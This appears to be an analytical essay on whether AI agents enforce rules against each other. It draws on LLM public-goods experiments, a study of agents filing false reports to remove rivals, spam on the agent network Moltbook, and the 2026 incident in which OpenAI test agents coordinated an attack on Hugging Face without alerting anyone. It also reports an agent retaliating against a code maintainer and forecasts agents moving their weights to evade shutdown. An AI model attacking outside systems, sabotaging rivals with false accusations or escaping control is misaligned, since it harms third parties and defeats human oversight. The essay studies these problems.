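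The models' stated reasons are consistent with this. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort these reasons into categories. o1-mini, whose contributions collapsed, mentioned free riding in 28% of its explanations for how much it contributed, compared with 0.1% for the cooperative models. But 83% of its explanations for its use of sanctions gave cooperative or other social reasons, close to the cooperative models' 91%. o1-mini therefore explained its sanctions differently from its contributions, though a model's explanation may not describe what produced its decision.

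People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded, with a punishment-to-reward ratio of 1.66, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished. If the published ratio counts tokens, each Llama agent spent about one token a round on punishment and most of the other 19 on rewards. Oliver had expected rewards to become expensive when nearly everyone cooperates, but the Llama agents kept paying for them.

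The threat of punishment probably wasn't what kept those agents contributing. In two extra runs, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cut the fine-to-fee ratio from 3 to 1, once by shrinking the fine and once by raising the fee. Llama agents still contributed 18.8 and 18.5 tokens, whereas human groups contribute much less when punishment is this inefficient. Agents that give nearly everything regardless of the ratio would probably have contributed without punishment, so their high contributions are weak evidence that enforcement works.

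### Agents that did not respond to punishment

In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had AI agents play the standard four-player public goods game. The agents were Qwen 2.5 models in six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo ran the game without punishment under 360 combinations of model size, wording and technical settings, and compared the results with those of the St. Gallen participants in Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter's experiment.

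Without punishment, the people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the agents' rose slightly on average at every size, by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens a round. Punishment makes people contribute more, but in a version that let agents punish, Teo describes the sanctions as "inert" and notes that agents targeted contributors. This antisocial punishment posed little threat to free riders.

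Teo explains the agents' behaviour with level-k theory, which classifies players by how many steps they take in reasoning about one another. A level-0 player ignores the others, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on. On this account, a model recalls a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and keeps to it, without revising its expectations between rounds. This would also explain why punishment had no effect, since a fine deters future free riding only if the player comes to expect more fines.

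Two further tests support this account. When Teo told the largest model how much the others contributed on average, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token the others gave on average, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7, so it could respond to others' behaviour when the prompt stated it outright. It also contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did. But when the prompt said the current round was the last, it contributed its usual amount in all but one of the settings.

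A selfish player who used backward induction would have contributed nothing in the last round. The second-order free-rider problem assumes similar reasoning, because each player has to realize that somebody else might do the punishing. These models showed little sign of such reasoning, so their failure to enforce cooperation doesn't tell us much about agents that can reason this way. Teo points out that the pattern may change with capability, because larger models in a benchmark by Affonso did stop cooperating in the last round.

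### Sanctions and complaints in a marketplace

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested punishment in a simulated barter economy. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two, so they had to barter. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it produced and gained 3 for each unit of a needed good it consumed. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing in return.

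The simulation lasted 200 rounds. After the first 50, the researchers gradually added 16 "trolls", traders programmed to always cheat. They ran the market once with communication alone and once with each of seven additions.

| Addition to the market | How it worked | Points per honest agent, rounds 1–50 | Points per honest agent, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A program carried out the trade if both sides agreed to use it | 359 | 1,556 |
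| Changing partners | Agents cut links with cheats and sought new ones | 339 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | A program warned, fined and then suspended offenders | 318 | 1,288 |
| None | Agents could only talk | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A program charged 6 points for a breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone saw a score based on past trades | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | An agent paid 1 point to accuse a cheat | 206 | 852 |
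| Costly sanctions | An agent paid 1 point to take 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

Agents earned the least in the market with costly sanctions. Ng and Shen conclude that each agent left the punishing to others, and that this confirms the second-order free-rider problem. They base this on the low earnings, which don't fit the explanation well. An agent that never punishes loses nothing by having the option, so if every agent had left punishing to the rest, the market should have done about as well as the one with communication alone.

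Instead, each agent earned 129 points less in the first 50 rounds, before any trolls had arrived. If sanctions caused the whole difference, each agent must have spent about 0.65 points a round on average to punish others and lost three times as much to others' sanctions. That would mean the agents punished too much. The extra option may also have distracted the models from trading, or the result may be chance, since Ng and Shen ran each version only once. A count of who sanctioned whom would show whether the agents spent points to punish defectors.

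In the complaint system, an agent gave up 1 point to file a complaint. A guilty defendant lost 5 points, and the victim received 3. If the complaint was false or invalid, the filer lost another 2 points. A victim who complained therefore gained 2 points by winning and lost 3 by losing, so complaining was worthwhile on average only if the chance of success was above 60%. A bystander who complained on a victim's behalf lost a point even if the complaint succeeded.

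Ng and Shen think agents seldom used the system because of the fee and the risk of a fine. That makes sense for bystanders, but real victims had good reason to complain, since the adjudicator checked complaints against a public record of trades and they should have won nearly every time. Before any trolls arrived, agents in this market also earned far less than agents with communication alone, and unused complaints can't explain that.

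None of the three additions that beat communication alone required anyone to pay to punish. Mediation prevented cheating. Agents who changed partners simply stopped dealing with a cheat, much like Panchanathan and Boyd's shunners. Ng and Shen took that idea from Fu and colleagues, who had found that cooperation in a public goods game rose from 0.19 to 0.85 when agents could cut links with cheats. The regulator imposed graduated sanctions automatically. But contracts and reputation didn't require a punisher to pay either, and both did worse than communication alone, so the ranking only partly fits what the second-order problem would predict.

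In the market with mediation, Ng and Shen also replaced the programmed trolls with language models instructed to sabotage it. The most damaging models cited real trades but added false claims about a trader's motives, and they flooded honest agents with bait offers. Honest agents could check the trade on the public record but not the motive. Honest agents earned 13% less over the whole run than with the programmed trolls, and they traded with each other 28.5% less in the first 50 rounds after the attack began. Communication that helps agents warn each other can also spread false accusations.

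### False reports against competitors

In the marketplace, an accusation could damage trust, but it can do far more harm if it triggers a penalty. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied agents that could report each other and have each other removed. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the simulation.

The simulations used three environments, each with rules adapted from real policies. In the first, agents advertised products on social media, and 64 simulated users voted for the posts they liked best. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request, and five simulated users chose the winner. In the third, agents fished a shared lake that started with 3,000 fish, and the fishery closed permanently if the stock fell below 100.

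Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds. Half of the agents were good and half were bad, and all were versions of Qwen3-Next-80B. Ye and Steinhardt created one kind of bad agent by training the model further on bad advice and insecure computer code. None of that material concerned advertising, chatbots or fishing, but earlier research had found that such narrow training can cause behaviour that developers do not want (misalignment) in unrelated tasks. They created the other bad agents through prompts. They told some to win at all costs, gave others the same instruction with a hint that enforcement could eliminate rivals, and told others outright to file reports for that purpose.

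In the simplest version, any report removed its target at once. The badly trained agents broke the rules more often than the good ones in all three environments. In social media and chatbots, they also filed a much larger share of false reports, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. One badly trained agent planned to report an agent with a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Ye and Steinhardt got similar results when they repeated the experiment with another model, GPT-OSS-120B.

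In the fishing simulation, by contrast, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate. An agent that overfishes leaves less for everyone, so even a selfish competitor gains by having the real offender removed. These agents broke rules themselves while enforcing them on others, which Heckathorn called hypocritical cooperation. Agents told to win at all costs, however, filed so many false reports in this simulation that hardly any agents were left after three rounds.

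The numbers of false reports are approximate, because Ye and Steinhardt used another language model to decide who had broken a rule. That model missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that a more expensive judge identified, so some of the reports counted as false were probably true. These errors are unlikely to explain the gap between good and bad agents, since the same model judged both.

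These false reports resemble antisocial punishment, but they have a clearer material motive. The social media users had a fixed number of votes. With 16 agents, the average was at most 4 votes each, and removing one agent raised that limit to about 4.3 for the rest. All the remaining agents benefited equally, whoever had filed the report. False reporters could have faced a free-rider problem if reporting had required them to give something up, but it didn't, so no agent had reason to wait for another to do it.

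### Reputation for accurate reporting

Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling reports:

- **Naive** removes anyone who is reported.
- **Checked** has a small, inexpensive language model check each report, and removes the target only if that model finds a clear violation.
- **Backfire** does the same, but removes the reporter if the checking model rejects the report.
- **RepVote** gives more weight to agents whose earlier reports were accurate.
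- **EscRepVote** also makes each further false report more damaging to the reporter's reputation.

In RepVote, an agent with v accurate and f false reports has the reputation

ρ = (α + v)/(α + β + v + f).

The researchers set α to 2 and β to 1, so a new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. When an agent files a report, the system adds that agent's reputation to the target's suspicion score. The system checks the target only when this score reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is enough, but an agent with a poor record needs others to report the same target. After a check, the system updates every reporter's reputation and resets the suspicion score to zero.

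RepVote has a weakness. An agent can keep its reputation at 2/3 while filing one false report for every two accurate ones. EscRepVote closes this gap with

ρ = (α + v)/(α + β + v + k·f(f + 1)/2),

where k is 3. The first false report counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine, so the total after three is 18. One false report lowers a new agent's reputation from 2/3 to 1/3, compared with 1/2 in RepVote. To return to 2/3, it needs 6 accurate reports after one false report, 18 after two and 36 after three. Out of 100 reports, an agent that never lets its reputation fall below 2/3 can make 33 false ones in RepVote but only 5 in EscRepVote.

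The penalties grow with repetition, like the village fines Ostrom described, but they apply to agents that misuse enforcement. A reporter that has lost all its influence can still stay in the simulation unless other agents' reports lead to its removal.

Ye and Steinhardt compared the five by measuring what share of rule-breakers and what share of rule-keepers each removed. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. Each figure below is an average of eight runs.

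| Environment and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Social media** | | | | | |
| Bad training | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Hint to misuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Told to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| **Chatbots** | | | | | |
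| Bad training | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Hint to misuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Told to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| **Fishing** | | | | | |
| Bad training | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Hint to misuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
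| Told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its lowest score was 1.77. Backfire scored highest in five settings, in all of which agents had been given a hint or an instruction to misuse reports. Those agents filed so many false reports that Backfire removed them. But Backfire also removed good agents for honest mistakes and for errors by the checking model, and in one setting it did worse than chance.

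Small differences in the table mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt tested other values of k, they also reran EscRepVote with k at 3, averaging only four runs. Its score for badly trained agents on social media was 3.40 instead of 2.76. The case for EscRepVote depends on its consistency across settings, since it scored highest in only four.

### Penalties for rejected reports

Agents lost nothing by filing a report in any of the five versions. An agent could report as many others as it liked in a round, and nobody told the target who had reported it, which made revenge difficult. The prompt said that every agent was responsible for reporting violations. Ye and Steinhardt therefore tested whether a system can withstand agents that report too much, but they largely left out agents that shirk reporting.

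In early trials of the chatbot contest, however, agents concentrated on writing a good answer and rarely reported an opponent, even for a clear violation. The researchers then added a line asking every agent to consider whether its last opponent had broken a rule. The agents would have lost nothing by reporting, so their failure to do so wasn't free riding in the usual sense. But it shows that agents may not report violations even when reporting has no downside, and Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that many violations may have gone unreported.

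Penalties for rejected reports bring the second-order problem back. Suppose n agents share a fixed number of votes equally, and one of them considers reporting a rival under Backfire. If the system accepts the report, the reporter's share rises from 1/n to 1/(n − 1) of the votes. If the system rejects it, the reporter loses its whole share of 1/n. The possible loss is n − 1 times the possible gain, so an agent that cares only about votes should report only if the probability q that the system accepts the report satisfies

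q > 1 − 1/n.

With 16 agents, the reporter has to be about 94% sure that the system will agree, and with 64 agents more than 98%. If it leaves the report to someone else, it gets the same gain and takes no risk. Backfire therefore discourages false reports, but it also gives honest agents a strong incentive to stay silent unless the violation is obvious. The results in the table can't show how much silence this would cause, because the reporting instructions mentioned only that the target might be banned.

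EscRepVote is less likely to silence anyone, since a rejected report reduces only the reporter's future influence. That loss gives an agent that cares only about its own votes little reason to hold back, but an agent that wants others to take its reports seriously might report only clear cases.

Over a longer period, however, the formula treats active reporters worse than inactive ones. Suppose an honest agent is wrong in one report out of 20. After 100 reports, five of them false, its score is still just above 2/3. After 120 reports, six of them false, its score is below 2/3, and the system no longer acts on its reports alone. An agent that never reports anyone stays at 2/3. This matters little in 15 rounds, but a permanent platform would need to stop counting old mistakes or score reporters by their error rate.

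Ye and Steinhardt suggest that a platform could obtain more reports by paying a small bonus for accurate ones, or by requiring every agent to review a randomly chosen agent from time to time in order to stay. The requirement would make failing to help with enforcement an offence, as a metanorm does, and the platform would notice a missing review at once. But an agent could still submit a careless review, and the platform would have to spend resources checking its quality.

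### Prompts, published games and older models

These studies' results are hard to compare because their instructions to agents differed widely. Ng and Shen told agents that they had no obligation to cooperate and should maximise their own utility. Ye and Steinhardt told agents that reporting was everyone's responsibility, and gave some of the good agents an additional prompt about integrity and shared principles. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues avoided stating any goal. When they retold the rules as a story about a community project, o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 46% of its decisions, down from 69%, although this was a single run. Developers who deploy agents will also write instructions for them, so sensitivity to wording is a real property of such agents, but it means that one prompt can't establish how willing a model is to punish.

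A person who pays to punish someone in a laboratory game takes home less money. A model's game tokens are numbers in the text it receives, and they affect its decisions only as far as its training and instructions give them weight. So even if models often gave up game tokens to punish others, that would be weak evidence that an agent would give up computing time, money or progress on its task to punish another agent in practice.

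The models were probably also trained on the large economics literature about public goods games, which covers both what selfish players should do and what people actually do. A model may therefore be repeating the textbook answer when it contributes nothing, or a famous result when it joins the group with sanctions. Such recall would explain Teo's finding that a model responded to the type of game but ignored the last round, though Teo did not examine the models' internal workings. The advertising and chatbot contests have no standard solution to recall, so the false reports there are harder to dismiss, especially because the badly trained agents were never told to misuse the system.

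The main limitation of the findings about paying to punish is the age of the models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their simulations between January and March 2025, on some of the first reasoning models. The marketplace and level-k studies appeared in 2026 but used DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5, which date from 2024. Ye and Steinhardt's agents were somewhat newer, but still well behind the strongest models available when the study appeared. More capable agents might be better at working out that they can leave punishment to others, or at recognising when it is worth punishing someone themselves, and we can't tell from these experiments which to expect.

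## What deployed AI agents, companies and governments did about violations in 2026

By 2026, AI agents were also meeting each other outside simulations, on public websites and in developers' computer systems. They sometimes objected when other agents broke rules but rarely did anything that could stop those agents. People did the expensive work of acting against violations, mainly at a company that agents had attacked and in taxpayer-funded government offices.

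### Complaints on a social network for agents

Moltbook is a social network, similar to Reddit, where only AI agents can post, comment and vote. Agents usually join through OpenClaw, free software that runs an agent continuously on its owner's computer. Every half hour, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it, reading recent posts and sometimes commenting or posting.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments to see whether agents warned each other about risky instructions. They counted a post as "action-inducing" if it contained any term from a list that included "run", "should" and "how to", and 18.4% of posts did. They also sorted comments by keyword, counting those that contained "unsafe" or "don't do this" as enforcing a norm. Such warnings made up a larger share of comments on action-inducing posts than on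 other posts. Overall, endorsements outnumbered warnings, and most comments were neither.

These word lists are crude. "Do" and "use" were also on the first list, so a harmless remark could count as an instruction. A post about running software is also more likely than a poem to attract the word "risky", whether or not it breaks a norm. And with only one comment for every seven posts, at least 85% of the posts in the data had no comment at all, let alone a warning. (The data came from periodic snapshots of the site, which may have missed many comments.)

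A flood of spam on Moltbook in February 2026 provided a clearer test. Agents posted coded messages for creating and trading tokens under a scheme called mbc-20, and on 9 February these messages made up 96% of all posts. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, looked at 160 communities unrelated to cryptocurrency and found the messages in 47. Agents discussed the scheme in 30 of those 47, and at least one agent complained in 21 of the 30. Complaints therefore appeared in 45% of the communities that the messages had reached. Feng and colleagues report 70% because they count only the communities that discussed the scheme.

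The messages had not reached 113 of the communities, but agents also complained in 30 of these. Feng and colleagues see this as enforcement across community boundaries, which would make the complainers third parties. But one complaint they quote is about the agent's own feed, which may contain posts from many communities, so some of these agents may have been victims. In total, 305 of the 886 posts that discussed the scheme were complaints, on a network with more than a million posts that month. We can't tell from these counts whether any spammer took notice.

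### Why a complaint is not a sanction

Unlike a fine, a complaint on Moltbook takes only a little computing budget from the complaining agent's owner, and nothing from the offender unless the offender cares what other agents think.

Guala found that verbal rebukes can be a serious penalty in small societies, where people have to go on living together. Moltbook lacks that pressure. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments in *Form Without Function* and found that 91.4% of authors never returned to the discussions under their own posts. A warning under a post may still protect other readers, but it is unlikely to deter the author.

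A downvote is closer to a fine, because it lowers the score of a post or comment, and the voter also gives up nothing to cast it. Yet only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments received one. Agents seldom voted on comments at all, but about 170 times as many comments received an upvote as a downvote. Leaked passwords for online services and discussions of how to attack computers stayed on the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook looks like a social network but doesn't function as one.

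This doesn't look like second-order free riding, since downvoting was no burden to the agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that agents follow their checklist. When Moltbook introduced posting limits and content filters, the agents' behaviour changed at once. But they ignored advice to upvote good posts or stay on topic until it became an explicit step in the checklist. Ye and Steinhardt's chatbots needed a similar prompt before they reported violations.

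The sceptical findings are compatible with the other two studies. Agents wrote warnings and complaints, perhaps because they had learned from human conversations full of them. The studies contain little evidence that these objections changed other agents' behaviour, but the platform's own limits clearly changed it.

### Silence during the attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident of the year happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages on a shared board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and did real damage outside the test.

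OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the records, including the agents' written reasoning. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the best evidence so far on how capable agents respond to each other's violations.

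Wijk and colleagues did not count how many agents refused to take part. The 500 that didn't join can't be treated as objectors, since many of them were probably not active at the time. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board, more than 90% joined, some perhaps only briefly, so at most about 50 active agents stayed out, for whatever reason. The researchers describe one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused any involvement, and another that avoided the most damaging steps but otherwise carried on.

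They also searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of telling a person what was happening. They found between three and six, none of which did so. Some decided it was not their task. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one. A few agents took their concerns to the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

An objection from another agent could be enough to stop an agent from going further. In one case, an agent asked the board for permission to take a further step and dropped the idea after another agent refused on ethical grounds. No penalty was necessary because the first agent had already chosen to ask. More often, agents defended the group's own rules. They protested when others ignored a shared instruction to wait, and pressed each other to keep promises to take risks for the group. Peer pressure could also support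 a harmful project, as Boyd and Richerson's model would suggest.

### Shared aims or shirking?

Few of these agents seem to have wanted enforcement, so they were probably not waiting for another agent to provide it. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly and hoped to benefit from each other's efforts to get a passing score anyway. Alerting a person would probably have ended those efforts.

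Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and Wijk and colleagues noticed none trying to free ride on the work of others. Agents willing to take that risk seem unlikely to have kept quiet just to avoid the effort of sending a message.

The volunteer's dilemma gives another reason to doubt that they were shirking. If each agent had valued stopping the attack at ten times the trouble of reporting it, the formula for that game puts the chance that none of them would report it at less than one in ten, however many agents there were. The silence of roughly 1,200 agents suggests that they placed little value on reporting or had no practical way to do it.

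We can't fully separate those two explanations using this incident. Reporting is harder for an agent with no obvious person to contact than for one with a reporting button, and we don't know how many agents would have used a button. But the lack of a reporting channel doesn't explain why so many joined the attack.

The evidence is also limited because the researchers had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on another OpenAI model to read most of the material. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* highlights their admission that they could not rule out being misled by this model. The count of three to six agents is therefore approximate, and the researchers noticed the absence of free riding but did not measure it.

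Platformer also quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, who worries that AI systems coordinate better and much faster than people. If he is right, agents may sometimes overcome free-rider problems that a human group could not. That would help outsiders only if they wanted the agents to achieve their shared aim.

### What the victim and the rival developers did

When agents break into another company's systems, the developer that ran them is the obvious target for a sanction. Several organisations responded to OpenAI's incident, and some responses demanded much more of them than others. The table's estimates of those demands are rough judgements, not published figures.

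| Who acted | What they did | Cost to them | What it could make a developer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Disclosed and investigated the attack | Staff time and some embarrassment | Nothing directly |
| More than 20 state attorneys general | Asked Congress to regulate | Very little | Nothing unless Congress acts |
| The White House and AI companies | Agreed a voluntary accord | Very little, unless the companies keep their promises | Nothing against its will |
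| Senators Hawley and Murphy | Introduced a liability bill | Little money, but some political risk | Nothing unless the bill becomes law |
| Federal Trade Commission | Opened an inquiry and sent subpoenas | Staff time | Hand over documents |
| California | Investigated and sued OpenAI | Staff time and the risk of losing | Change its practices and pay, if the state wins |

Hugging Face acted first, disclosing the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions and described the flaws in its own systems that let them in. Like the Spanish farmer waiting for his water, Hugging Face had good private reasons to investigate, since it needed to secure its systems and reassure its customers. Other companies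 and government investigators could then use its findings without sharing the work.

OpenAI published a detailed account of its own and opened its records to METR and Redwood, although Platformer notes that nothing required it to disclose so much. METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits, and the researchers estimate they used about $400,000 worth. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents affected some of their decisions about the report, though they stand by its conclusions. Investigators who need a company's permission risk losing access if they are too severe. This risk is milder than the revenge in Nikiforakis's experiment, but it could also make people less willing to enforce a rule.

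Rival developers mostly offered sympathy. Ethan Perez, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on making AI systems behave as intended, said that no company had a robust solution and that others should act as if the incident had happened to them. Anthropic's own models had tried to get into government websites, and one had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. A company whose own models misbehave has reason to be lenient with others, as the villagers of Yamanaka had during the depression. The villagers' trouble was temporary, but the developers' may not be, because they expect their agents to become more capable.

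OpenAI also paused some work on its Astra model and delayed a launch. This was probably expensive, but a company that follows a rule itself does not thereby enforce it on others.

### Letters, promises and a bill

Much of the public response was to ask someone else to act. In July, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies, including senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, called on the US government to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. ITWeb reported that more than 20 state attorneys general later urged Congress to regulate large AI models. Signing a letter takes little effort, and its effect depends on whether the recipient does the harder work requested.

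A state may ask for regulation because it reasonably believes that national rules would do more good than 50 separate investigations, and not to avoid work. But until Congress passes those rules, a letter doesn't deter any developer who expects no enforcement to follow.

The White House preferred a voluntary accord, which technology leaders signed on 29 September and President Trump called "morally binding". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that at a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. If each company is willing to spend more on safety as long as its rivals do, the accord might still help them start by reassuring each that the others will. But the signatories would also need to find out whether the others were keeping the promise, and the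 promise alone gives no one a reason to penalise those who break it.

Trump argues that new restrictions could hold back American technology, so his administration shares the developers' aim of moving quickly. It also openly prefers light enforcement. Second-order free riding therefore isn't the obvious explanation for the government's restraint either, because a free rider would want others to enforce the rules strictly.

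Senator Josh Hawley took more of a risk when he chaired the hearing and argued that developers should pay for the harm their agents cause, as other manufacturers do for faulty products. This put him at odds with much of his own party and the White House. He and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes. The bill would make those who develop or operate the agents liable, not the agents themselves, as the headline suggests.

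The bill would extend the main federal law against hacking to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. The federal government and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations. If passed, the bill would make punishment easier, because governments would no longer have to rely on laws written for other cases.

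### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Keith (2026) reported the next day, in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations. It later sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, which are legal demands but not penalties, for documents about their security incidents and safeguards.

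California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November, after its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation in September and served the company with a subpoena by October. Bonta claimed that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large, and broke a state law against unfair and deceptive business practices.

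According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but it told California's investigators about more than 80. These figures are unproven, and most of the incidents have not been shown to be successful attacks on other companies. If the figures are right, a body with legal powers learned of far more incidents than the company had chosen to disclose publicly. Other states, the FTC and Congress can now use the higher figure without having done the investigation themselves.

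California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with any profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order to change OpenAI's practices, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000 in penalties. That is about the value of the free computing credits METR and Redwood's researchers used, and the state could easily spend more than that on the case. If it did, its fine-to-fee ratio would be below 1, compared with the usual 3 in laboratory experiments.

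A court could count many more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement separately. Even then, the standard penalties would probably be too small to worry a company like OpenAI. The bigger threats are the loss of profits and, above all, an order to change how it tests its models.

Such an order would protect companies and internet users far beyond California, but the state's taxpayers would have paid for the case. This is the second-order problem among governments. Inside California, compulsory taxes largely solve the problem. Bonta doesn't pay for the lawsuit himself, and as an elected official he may gain from it. No similar arrangement makes other states share the cost.

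California also had unusual reasons to act alone. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and the state has a large legal department. That makes it the obvious volunteer among the states, like the strongest member in Przepiorka and Diekmann's groups.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over claims that its chatbot had hurt children and given dangerous advice. An attorney general has a stronger reason to act when residents say that a product has injured them than when agents attack a company elsewhere. Passengers in the Athens underground similarly distinguished between violations that affected them directly and those that did not.

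OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI developer had identified. That may be true, but one enforcer can rarely pursue every offender at once. If California wins, the other developers will have reason to expect that they could be sued next.

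## Whether distributed enforcement against powerful AI agents would stall

California could sue over the attack on Hugging Face because the AI agents responsible belonged to a company, OpenAI. An agent that ran on several companies' computers and paid its own bills would be much harder to stop. Stopping it would require distributed enforcement, in which many separate parties act and none can compel the others to join. If each party decides alone and expects the others to do little, enforcement is likely to stall. Enforcement is more likely to succeed if the parties agree in advance who will act, or if one of them can stop the agent without help.

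### What each enforcer could withhold

A state can fine an agent's owner or order others to act. Most other enforcers would punish an agent by refusing to supply something it needs.

| Enforcer | What it could withhold | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and model providers | Computing power, access to the model | A customer's payments, possible claims for breach of contract |
| Platforms | Accounts, an audience, a place to sell | Fees, and users who follow the agent elsewhere |
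| Trading partners | Orders, data, payment | A profitable supplier or customer |
| Insurers | Cover | Premiums |
| States | Permission to operate | Staff time, tax revenue, political support |
| Other AI agents | Cooperation | Computing budget, progress on their own tasks |

Refusing to trade with an AI agent that breaks the rules resembles the shunning in Panchanathan and Boyd's model, except that a shunner gains by withholding a favour, while a company that refuses to trade usually gives up a profit. Refusing is easy if the agent has cheated the company itself, because the next deal may go badly too. If the agent harms only outsiders, its trading partners have to give up profitable deals to punish it.

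Money launderers don't want to check an agent's identity at all, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that even honest companies may prefer not to check too closely, because checking costs money, delays deals and drives away agents that won't identify themselves.

At present, one enforcer is often enough. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on OpenAI's computers throughout. As a last resort, somebody could have unplugged the machines.

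### What changes when the violator is powerful

Hyperdimensional expects this to change with "self-sovereign" agents, a term it takes from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song. Such agents would decide for themselves what to do, pay for their own computing, adapt to obstacles and move their weights (the numbers that make up a model) from one provider to another. This is a forecast, and the agents in July did not try to copy themselves. But it illustrates how an agent's power can raise the number of enforcers needed to stop it. If an agent runs on eight providers and can keep going with any three, six must cut it off to stop it, and a provider that acts alone only loses a customer.

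Each sanction also hurts a powerful agent less. A buyer can ruin an agent that has no other customers by leaving, but if the agent has a hundred equal customers, losing one takes away only 1% of its income.

Enforcers may also face retaliation, as punishers did in the laboratory. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* describes how an agent retaliated against Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the free code library Matplotlib for everyone who uses it. After he rejected the agent's code, it researched him and published a post that portrayed his decision as prejudiced. The person responsible for the agent later told him that it had acted with little oversight. This agent had no great power, but it could attack Shambaugh's reputation with little effort or risk.

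A powerful agent may not need to retaliate if those who would punish it depend on it. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* considers the US Department of War's decision to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the decision stands, contractors such as Amazon and Google will have to keep Anthropic's models out of their Pentagon work. The essay argues that once AI is part of everything these companies make, most would give up the Pentagon's business rather than their AI provider. Anthropic was a supplier in a dispute, not an agent that had broken a rule, but the same reasoning applies to any enforcer that relies on a violator's work.

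Finally, a violator with money can pay enforcers to do nothing, even without offering a bribe. A large order or a long contract gives a provider the same reason to leave the punishing to somebody else.

### An illustration with ten enforcers

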